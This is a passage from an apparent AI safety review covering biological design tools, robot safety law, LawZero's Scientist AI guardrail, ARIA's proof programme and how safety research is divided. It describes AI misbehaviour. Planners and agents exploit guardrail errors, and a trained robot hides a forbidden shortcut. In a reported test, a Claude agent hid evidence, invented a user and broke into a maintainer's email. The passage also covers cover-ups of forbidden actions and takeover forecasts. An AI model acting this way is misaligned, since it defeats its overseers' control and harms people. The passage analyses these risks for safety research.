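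The world model correctly judges all the slow routes and 99% of the fast ones. It wrongly predicts that the other nine fast routes are safe, perhaps because steam hides the cook's arm. The guardrail therefore allows 109 routes, of which nine are dangerous. A robot that picked one of these at random would choose a dangerous route about 8% of the time. But the planner picks the fastest allowed route, so it always chooses one of the nine. This happens even though the world model is right about 99.1% of the routes and no plan breaks the guardrail as written.

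This problem gets worse as the planner considers more routes. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one fast route looks safe is about 10% when the planner considers ten of them, 63% for 100, and over 99.9% for 900. Testing the world model on randomly chosen routes would miss the problem, because the planner does not choose at random.

Developers could reduce the risk by requiring two world models to agree that a route is safe. If each wrongly approved 1% of the 900 dangerous routes, independently of the other, the chance that both approved the same one would be about 9%. But models trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Developers could also penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar situations, but Byrnes warns that a strong penalty would stop the system from learning or inventing anything new. *H-JEPA might be technically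 alignable in a modified form* points out that people also talk themselves into bad plans that look brilliant. It suggests basing plans on scientific models more than on intuition, and continually resolving disagreements between AI systems and people.

LeCun's approach is already sound engineering for physical limits that a sensor can measure directly. A robot that stops when the force on its arm passes a threshold does not need a world model to predict the force or a neural network to define harm. Such a limit could stop the arm from pressing on the cook, but it would not prevent oil from spilling out of the pan.

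## What dangers do the other systems bring, and do the rules cover them?

Biological design tools could help someone make a virus or toxin more harmful, and robots can injure people directly. AI laws mostly don't cover the biological tools, because they select models by how general they are and by a threshold of training compute that no published biological model has reached. Machinery law covers robots better, but mainly by requiring safety functions to be separate from the part of the machine that learned its behaviour.

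### What biological design tools could add

Experts mostly worry that a chatbot will give a novice some of the knowledge of a trained biologist. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some biological design tools could advance the scientific frontier and so enable even skilled people to carry out deadlier attacks.

The evidence so far is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a biological model that generated a substantially modified virus, though one that infects bacteria, not people. It also notes that many AI-generated designs fail and that an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill. GPT-6.2's 10.9% success rate at designing small binders gives some idea of the difficulty, since binding is a single property and a working pathogen needs many at once. Researchers can't directly test whether AI helps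 someone make a dangerous agent, because making one could break the law and international treaties.

The two concerns are also starting to merge, because agents such as Claude can now run the design tools themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that this may reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

### How many tools are open, and how many have safeguards?

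RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises a review that rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source, so anyone can copy and run them.

A second study cited there found safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds documented safeguards on a similar share, 3.2%, or about 38 models. Nearly all frontier language models in the dataset have safeguards, and they make up more than half of those 38. Among the other models in the dataset, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release.

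These percentages overstate the problem in one way, because they include models that hardly need safeguards, such as one that predicts whether a drug will dissolve. The important figure is how many dangerous tools lack safeguards, but Epoch AI withholds the details from the public version of its database, presumably to avoid giving attackers a list.

One government's rules would cover only some of the developers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 tools across 76 countries. Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database, whereas a few companies produce the leading language models.

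### Does leaving out dangerous data work?

The best-documented safeguard is in Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, explain that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then checked the effect in three ways:

- Evo 2 was poor at predicting the next letter in the genomes of these viruses.
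- Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements.
- When the researchers deliberately tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random.

Excluding data worked better here than in Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably because a model learns less about these viruses from bacterial and human genomes than it learns about hacking from ordinary programming. It also seems to reduce general performance only slightly. Rivera (2025) reports in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* that neither the first Evo nor the open version of the protein model ESM3 lost much of it after similar filtering.

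Evo 2's public weights weaken this safeguard. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training might get around the exclusion of some kinds of virus from the training data, and Rivera reports that researchers trained the first Evo on excluded kinds soon after its release. Exclusion therefore stops casual misuse of the released model but does not stop a capable team with suitable data. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to help users restore filtered abilities, which would reduce the skill needed.

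A developer that keeps a model's weights private can enforce limits on its use. *Protein Set Transformer* reports, for example, that the AlphaFold 3 server refuses to make predictions for certain viral proteins. A design from any tool also has to become physical DNA before it can harm anyone, so companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request. In the United States this screening is voluntary. Rivera cites a test in which several screening programs missed more than 10% of worrying sequences that AI had redesigned, though the developers then updated the programs.

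### Injuries from robots and vehicles

Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most of them a fixed robot struck a worker, often during maintenance. Nearly all these machines followed programmed movements, so the count is of little use for judging the danger of robots controlled by a VLA or a language model. Nobody publishes a comparable injury rate for those robots. Benchmark failures are not a substitute, because a robot can fail at a task, such as handling a T-shirt, without hurting anyone.

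Self-driving cars have a much longer public record, and two accidents show how a wrong prediction can injure someone. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was not watching the road.

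In 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her. The software wrongly classified the accident as a side collision, so instead of staying still, which would have been safer, the robotaxi pulled over and dragged her about six metres.

A self-driving system's overall safety record can still be good. Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo has an interest in that result, but the distance is large enough to be informative, and no maker of general-purpose robots has comparable data.

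Robots that rely on remote help can also fail when that help is slow or cut off. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer, and some cars stopped in the road. A humanoid robot that lost its connection could not safely cut power to its motors, because it would fall over, possibly onto someone.

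Slow reactions are easier to quantify. Safety engineers work out how far a person must be from a machine when it starts to react:

distance = walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + a margin

The usual walking speed is 1.6 metres a second. If a sensor reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in another 0.3, the required distance is 0.64 metres before adding the safety margin. If the robot relied on GPT-6 Astra to notice the person, at 18.56 seconds per decision, the distance would be about 30 metres. A robot can therefore use a language model to choose its next action, but it needs a much faster system to decide when to stop.

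Simulation could also make an unsafe machine look safe. Suppose a robot completes a million simulated jobs without an accident, which suggests an accident rate below about three per million. But the simulator never generates wet floors, which occur in one of every 1,000 real jobs, and the robot injures someone in 5% of those. The real rate is then at least 50 per million, and running more simulated jobs would not reveal it. EU rules for approving automated vehicles therefore require manufacturers that use simulation as evidence to compare it with physical tests. The comparison catches errors in the situations that engineers think to test.

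### What machinery law requires of a learned controller

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that did not mention machine learning. It covers machines whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", and sets several requirements for their control systems:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
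- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Losing a wireless connection must not create a hazard.

If machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm, an independent body must assess that part before sale. This requirement does not apply if the learned policy only chooses movements and a conventional circuit handles the emergency stop, though the manufacturer must still assess the risks of the whole machine. It is also debatable whether a policy counts as "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after training, as they do in most VLAs.

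Existing standards encourage the same separation. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), commonly calls for safety functions that fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known reliability of components and duplicate the critical circuits. Nobody can calculate such a rate for a neural network with billions of weights, so leaving the network out of the safety function is sensible.

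This arrangement limits speed, force and reach well, whichever kind of model chooses the movements. It does much less to prevent harm that depends on meaning, such as a household robot handing a child the wrong bottle slowly, gently and within its permitted space. The standards also fit walking robots badly, because cutting their power does not make them safe. In 2025 an ISO committee was still drafting a standard for machines that have to balance. The US workplace safety regulator has no standard specific to robots and relies on general duties.

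### Why compute thresholds miss biological models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce biological risks, among others, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26. For a model like Evo 2, a good estimate of training compute is:

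operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, most of them single DNA letters, which works out to 2.25 × 10^24 floating-point operations of training compute. The table also lists the largest ESM3 model, using a figure from Brixi and colleagues, and two other models, using figures from Rivera.

| Model | Training operations | EU threshold is higher by | California's is higher by |
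|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 4.4 times | 44 times |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | 9.3 times | 93 times |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10^23 | 72 times | 725 times |
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10^20 | 47,000 times | 470,000 times |

Growth in training compute could close part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest protein language models has recently risen 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, compute would rise from Evo 2's level to the EU threshold in just over a year and to California's in about three. But Evo 2, released in February 2025, was still the largest fully open biological model a year later, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

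Crossing the threshold would probably not matter, because both laws also require a model to be general. The European Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language, images or video as a sign of generality, and Evo 2 generates DNA. The AI Act also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. Lowering the threshold alone would therefore bring in more language models but leave out most biological tools.

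Company frameworks have a different gap. The Frontier Model Forum finds that they usually define their biological threshold by what a model can do, in particular whether it would significantly help people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat. This is closer to the danger than a count of operations. But a tool that makes experts more dangerous might never meet the definition if only experts can use it. The frameworks also bind only the companies that write them, and most biological tools come from universities.

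### Rules based on capability or domain

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. On the figures above, that rule would have covered Evo 2, ESM3 and, narrowly, AlphaFold 3, but not RFdiffusion. The present administration rescinded the order. Rivera argues that RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, could create more hazards than a model that predicts the shapes of existing ones, though it used about 1/640 as much compute as AlphaFold 3. Epoch AI thinks that biological models are limited more by data than by computing power.

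The alternative is to name the dangerous ability and attach duties to it. In the RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (December 2026), Lee proposes an "if-then" framework that links specific abilities to prepared policy responses, and says that no existing mechanism does this. In *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), the policy researchers Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings want abilities shown in testing to trigger a delay before release, during which outside experts could, for instance, update DNA screening. They note that the US order of June 2026 on early government access to models concerns cyber security, and that its 30-day limit would be too short for biology.

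Such rules need reliable tests, but almost none exist. Most current tests measure accuracy, and accurate predictions of how a virus mutates are as useful for causing harm as for designing a vaccine. Developers tend to regard the risks as small and poorly defined.

The main objection to restricting access is that it would hinder science. Rivera points out that few university groups could afford to host a model on their own servers indefinitely, let alone vet the people who want to use it. Restricted access also makes results harder to check. When AlphaFold 3 appeared without its code, scientists complained that even the journal's reviewers had not seen it, and that others would waste effort rebuilding it. Limits on data could favour rich institutions that can collect their own. Rivera concludes that most current tools do not justify managed access, but that more capable ones soon might.

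The objection is strongest against rules that cover the whole domain. By RAND's ratings, 29 of the 57 leading tools would need no follow-up, and only the 13 rated "Red" would be obvious candidates for restriction. Public laboratories could host those 13 so that universities would not have to. Access to data could be managed similarly. The US health research programme All of Us gives scientists access to sensitive records once they have completed training and their institution has accepted responsibility. They need to apply only once.

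Even a well-targeted rule would come too late for the eight high-concern tools that are already fully open, because nobody can recall the copies. For these tools, screening DNA orders is more promising than regulating the model, and it works the same way whether a specialised tool or a language model produced the design.

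## Which alternatives to language models do safety organisations pursue?

Two well-funded safety programmes set out to build something other than a standard language model, and both have since moved closer to language models. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, wants to train a predictor with no goals of its own, but its first versions may be language models with extra training. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, and now mainly funds tools that frontier models can use to write such proofs. The researcher Steven Byrnes studies how to control brain-like AI, which nobody has built. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the richest of the four, has revealed almost nothing about its work on safety.

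### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, launched LawZero in June 2025. He thinks language models acquire goals that nobody chose. Imitating human writing can give them human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning can teach them to please people or exploit the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his alternative, Scientist AI, which is built around a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

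A language model also produces probabilities, but they concern which words come next. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a different way to train:

1. Software labels the training data. It records most text as a claim that somebody made, such as "this person wrote that the Earth is flat". It records only proofs, program outputs and direct measurements as facts.
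2. The predictor learns to explain these records. To explain the claim about the Earth, it has to estimate the probability that the Earth really is flat, alongside other explanations, such as the writer belonging to a group with false beliefs.
3. Training rewards the predictor only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of past data. What people do with its answers never affects the training.

Bengio and colleagues call the third condition consequence invariance. Without it, a predictor could score well by changing the world to fit its forecasts. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly.

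The predictor's target is the probability that Bayes' rule gives each theory:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory is more probable if it was plausible to begin with and made the observed data likely. The ideal answer to any question is the average of all theories' answers, weighted by these probabilities. No computer can list every theory, so a neural network estimates the average, either directly or by sampling some explanations and checking them.

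### How the veto works

LawZero's first aim is a guardrail that checks the actions another AI system proposes. Suppose an agent in a hospital wants to delete an old database to free up storage, and the guardrail considers two theories:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of serious harm from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the database | 95% | 0.1% |
| The pharmacy still depends on it | 5% | 60% |

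The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 3.1%. If the hospital sets a 1% limit, the guardrail blocks the deletion, even though the deletion would be almost harmless if the more likely theory is true.

The agent then finds logs showing that no program has read the database for a year. Suppose such logs would appear 99% of the time if nothing used the database, and 2% of the time if the pharmacy needed it only in emergencies. The probability of the pharmacy theory then falls to about 0.1%, the overall risk falls to 0.16%, and the guardrail lets the agent go ahead.

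Bengio and colleagues measure risk slightly differently, by how much an action raises the odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If leaving the database alone carried a 0.1% risk, deleting it would multiply the odds by about 32 before the agent found the logs and by 1.6 afterwards. An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), explores a more cautious rule, which uses the prediction of a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. The estimate from before the agent found the logs would then be 60% instead of 3.1%. This rule gives more protection when the probabilities are slightly wrong, but would also block more useful work.

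Neither rule helps if every theory leaves out the real danger. For example, if the database also controlled the hospital's door locks but nothing in the data suggested this, an honest predictor would still approve the deletion.

### What the safety proof covers

Even with an honest training target, training could by chance produce a predictor that misjudges harm in a dangerous way. The main theorem limits this chance:

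probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised networks by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

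The argument that R is tiny applies to harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to make perhaps 100 wrong judgements about each user, all in the same direction. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, because the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single misconception, for example that dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause thousands of mistakes, so the true probability could be far larger.

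The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't sample good predictors and count the dangerous ones. Experiments could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small enough.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its proof as a formal case based on assumptions, and excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built around the predictor. The hospital database also falls largely outside the proof, because one wrong approval would be enough to cause the harm.

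### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not released a model. LawZero's *Research* lists three works, two of which explain the case for Scientist AI. The third is an experiment on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models, which could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Bengio and colleagues state what the labelling step must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it.

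In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio described two planned tests. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger language model with the new objective. The second test would produce a more capable system at a lower cost, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

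The version trained from scratch would differ from language models in its main training objective, though it could use the same transformer design and much the same text. The version with extra training would still be a language model. It is the guardrail most likely to be ready soon, but it has the weakest theoretical support.

LawZero cannot compete with frontier labs by itself. It began with $40 million from donors (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*) and had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Canada and Germany have promised up to $300 million (PR Newswire, *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*). All of this money would pay for about two days of OpenAI's planned computing in 2026. Bengio thinks a full-scale model would cost billions, and hopes that a successful small one will persuade companies or governments to pay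 for the larger one.

Bengio also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a language model trained with the same resources, because it would learn causes instead of imitating what people say. No experiment has tested this. Wiblin objected that companies would already be investing in Scientist AI if Bengio were right. Bengio answered that they had not yet seen the mathematics and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Critics also worry that the project will finish too late to matter.

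A guardrail that monitors language models could be useful even if they stay dominant. Labs sometimes use the same language model as both agent and monitor, but a monitor trained differently is less likely to share the agent's faults. A monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the cost of training, though Bengio thinks a system that only predicts harm could be smaller.

An agent trained separately from the guardrail could also learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as a planner finds the errors in its world model. Bengio proposes that the guardrail estimate its own uncertainty and reject any action for which that uncertainty is too high. He also proposes that LawZero eventually train the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. The second solution is stronger, but LawZero can't use it when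 it attaches a guardrail to another company's model.

### Proofs about a power grid

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Bengio and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's surroundings behave. People can inspect it, unlike the world models that neural networks learn from video.
- A specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
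- A verifier checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple became the first director of a £59 million programme based on this idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for applications named energy networks as one possible use.

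A simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply. Suppose an AI system controls large batteries that correct the difference. Let x be the distance from 50 hertz. Each second, the batteries remove a fifth of that distance, while changes in supply and demand add a disturbance w:

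next x = 0.8x + w, where w is between −0.08 and 0.08

This equation is the world model. The specification is that x must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The proof is that if the grid is at most 0.4 hertz from its target, it can be at most 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.4 hertz away a second later. A grid that starts within 0.4 hertz of its target therefore stays there forever, which no number of simulations could establish.

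A real grid has thousands of variables, and a proof about a neural network that controls it may be impossible to find by hand. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, proposes that AI systems search for the proof and a small, trusted program checks it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the check means nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

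### What if the model of the world is wrong?

The usual objection is that no model of the world is complete. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm and a gas power station failed at almost the same time. The loss exceeded the grid operator's reserve, and about a million customers lost power. In the simplified grid, a disturbance of 0.2 hertz could push the frequency 0.52 hertz from its target. In a failure like the one in 2019, the proof would still be correct, but the real grid would no longer match its assumptions.

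One reply is to build uncertainty into the model by allowing for larger disturbances and checking whether the proof still holds. In this example it holds up to 0.1 hertz. Beyond that, these batteries cannot guarantee the specification, so the engineers know before an accident that they need more batteries.

Ammann's thesis also includes a monitor that compares observations with the model, and a backup controller that can take over. If the frequency moved by 0.2 hertz in one second, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong. If the frequency had started at 50 hertz, the backup would have time to act, perhaps by disconnecting some customers. If it had already been 0.4 hertz away, it would pass the limit before the backup could respond. These safeguards therefore work best where a model's errors become visible before they cause harm. That is often true of machines, but much less so of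 an AI adviser that slowly changes people's beliefs.

The specification can also be incomplete. A controller could keep a grid at the right frequency while cutting off a hospital. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can write a formula for harm in matters involving people and society. Scientist AI avoids the need for a formula by describing harm in ordinary language and becoming more cautious when the description is ambiguous. But it produces a probability estimate, which is much weaker than a proof.

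### How ARIA changed course

ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would develop the machine learning for the programme. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. ARIA moved the money to software for writing and checking proofs.

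Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. ARIA also dropped the next funding round for physical systems such as energy networks and moved its main applications to cyber security, though it let existing projects finish. Ammann says the direction changed because AI is progressing quickly and a timely international agreement to require gatekeepers has become less likely.

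The programme, which ends in late 2027, no longer tries to offer a rival to frontier models. It expects large numbers of AI agents to write software along with proofs that the software is correct. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military project gives some reason for optimism, since its verified software withstood sustained attacks by experts, including in a helicopter with people on board. Few other projects did the same because writing the proofs took so much work, which AI could reduce considerably.

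This makes the programme more useful than the original plan in a world of language models. Labs could train their models on its tools, because a proof must cover every case and is harder to cheat than a set of tests. But a proof that a firewall is correct doesn't reveal the intentions of the AI that wrote it, and an attacker could still get in with a stolen password. Ammann acknowledges that the benefits depend partly on whether frontier models remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

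### Steven Byrnes and brain-like AI

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the research non-profit Astera, expects that the most dangerous AI may learn more like a brain than like today's language models. His 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds a world model over a lifetime. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces rewards such as the pleasure of eating, and genes largely determine how it works. An AI with the same structure would be a reinforcement-learning agent with a learned world model, of which Dreamer is a very simple example.

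A brain-like agent poses a different alignment problem from a language model. A language model first learns from human writing, which gives it a rough idea of how people behave and what they value. A brain-like agent might lack this, and its goals would come mainly from its reward function. Programmers would have to write that function before the agent had learned any concepts, so they could not simply reward it when "the user is well".

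Rewarding visible behaviour can also encourage misconduct that goes unnoticed. Suppose a robot gains 5 points by taking a forbidden shortcut and loses 10 if somebody notices, which happens 30% of the time. The shortcut earns 2 points on average, so training encourages it. If better inspection raised the detection rate to 60%, the average would fall to −1, but the robot could make it positive again by learning to hide the shortcut.

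People sometimes feel guilty about things that nobody saw, which suggests that the brain's social rewards depend on thoughts as well as observed behaviour. Byrnes therefore studies how the brain produces social instincts, in the hope that engineers could build something similar. In 2024 he published a hypothesis about how innate brain circuits might give rise to compassion and the desire for approval. However, rewarding an agent based on its thoughts would require a reliable way to read them, and the agent might learn to think in ways that this method missed.

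So far the programme has produced explanations, hypotheses and detailed criticism of other people's plans, including LeCun's and Silver and Sutton's. It has not produced a reward function that anyone has shown to be safe, and Byrnes does not claim to have one. He is not trying to build a competitive AI system, so the value of the work depends on whether somebody else builds the kind he describes. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are the most obvious candidates. If language models stay dominant, much of the neuroscience will matter less, but his argument about hidden cheating will become more important as labs use more reinforcement learning.

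### Safe Superintelligence

Very little is publicly known about SSI's safety research. At the company's launch, its founders said they would develop safety and capability together and keep safety ahead. They did not explain how they would do this or how they would measure whether safety was ahead.

In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever suggested that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, since the AI would itself be sentient. However, caring about all sentient life equally might leave human interests with little weight if AI systems count as sentient and greatly outnumber people. Sutskever also thought it would help to limit the power of the strongest systems, and had come to look more favourably on releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it can do.

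None of this describes a training method, a test or a result that outsiders could check. SSI has not said whether its system will be a language model. By April 2025, SSI had raised about ten times as much as Canada and Germany have offered LawZero, so it can afford serious experiments, but outsiders cannot judge whether its approach would be competitive. Its work also cannot make other companies' language models safer unless it publishes methods they can use.

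## How should safety research be divided?

Most technical safety researchers should probably keep working on language models, but the group preparing for other kinds of AI, perhaps 4% of the field in 2025, looks too small. How much it should grow depends mainly on how much language model research would carry over to whatever replaced those models.

### How many people, and how much money?

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand by 2025. A count of organisations from September 2025 puts about 620 people in technical research and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It labels each technical organisation by its main subject, and adding up the labels gives a rough division:

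| Main subject | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language model safety, including control and monitoring | 97 | 16% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Theory, provable safety, brain-like AI and LawZero | 24 | 4% |
| Mixed or other | 252 | 40% |

Interpretability and evaluation groups mostly study language models, so at least half of these researchers probably do. The true share is probably higher, because the mixed group includes Google DeepMind's safety staff and several training programmes.

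The count is rough. It misses many university and Chinese researchers, appears to list one organisation twice, and includes only one person for ARIA, although ARIA's programme funds many people elsewhere. LawZero has also grown from about 10 people to 40 since the count. Even so, the true number of people working on alternatives would have to be several times the number counted to reach a fifth of the field.

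Funding for safety research is growing faster than its staff. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Some grants are counted twice, and several forecasts are guesses. The bulletin also leaves out what the labs spend on their own safety teams. The expected 2026 total is less than 4% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing this year.

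The bulletin does not break down the money by kind of AI system, but the funders' descriptions give some idea. The labs concentrate on the models they sell. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that develops ways to train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether it stays that way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for research on open-weight models, including how to improve a model's defensive cyber skills more than its offensive ones.

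Other funders describe their aims more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international coalition that funds research on AI alignment in general. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects joined the coalition in February. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for people to found new safety initiatives, seeks "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Safety for systems other than language models would fit that description, but so would many problems with language models.

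### The case for concentrating

Language models already cause the kinds of problems that safety researchers used to describe in thought experiments. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano described a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on a Claude agent. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, it hid evidence, invented a supportive user and broke into the maintainer's email. Nobody has reported a protein model or a video model doing anything similar.

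Other systems also increasingly depend on language models. VLAs start from them, agents built on them operate the biological design tools, and OpenAI now uses its main models for robotics. Better ways to train or monitor language models would therefore make many of these systems safer too.

The strongest reason to concentrate is that there may be little time. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In November he began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military.

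Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year is nearer to 10% than to 1%, and that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about a third if development does not slow. These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano based his alarm partly on events of the previous three to six months, which he thinks resemble what people might see shortly before a disaster.

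Slow research is worth much less if superintelligence arrives soon. If it had a one-in-three chance of arriving each year, a project lasting t years would have a (2/3)^t chance of finishing first, which is 54% for 18 months and 13% for five years. (Christiano gave the one-in-three figure only for the next year.) Any superintelligence that arrives that soon will also probably come from today's labs and have much in common with their current models.

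Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities accordingly. For years its main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says the team now favours work likely to help immediately or within six to 18 months. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing, so the team wants to detect misbehaviour from the models' internal activity. It also has real incidents to investigate, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

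The team still does some basic science on how models think and how training in one situation affects behaviour in another. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, giving up on ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems it could solve directly (Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards practical work on current models within about a year of each other.

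### The case for hedging

A new kind of AI could spread faster than researchers can prepare for it. In less than a year, OpenAI's main models displaced its plan to build robots around Sora. A move away from language models might be just as quick, and AI systems that automate AI research could make it even quicker. Christiano's forecast also supports some hedging, because a rapid series of discoveries might change the basic design of the models.

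Safety research is slower to build up. Technical safety staff have grown by about 21% a year since 2010. At that rate, a group of 50 people would take 15 years to reach 950. Even at the faster pace that 80,000 Hours reports for the whole field since 2017, it would take about seven years. A crisis would attract people from other areas, but they would need time to learn the new systems.

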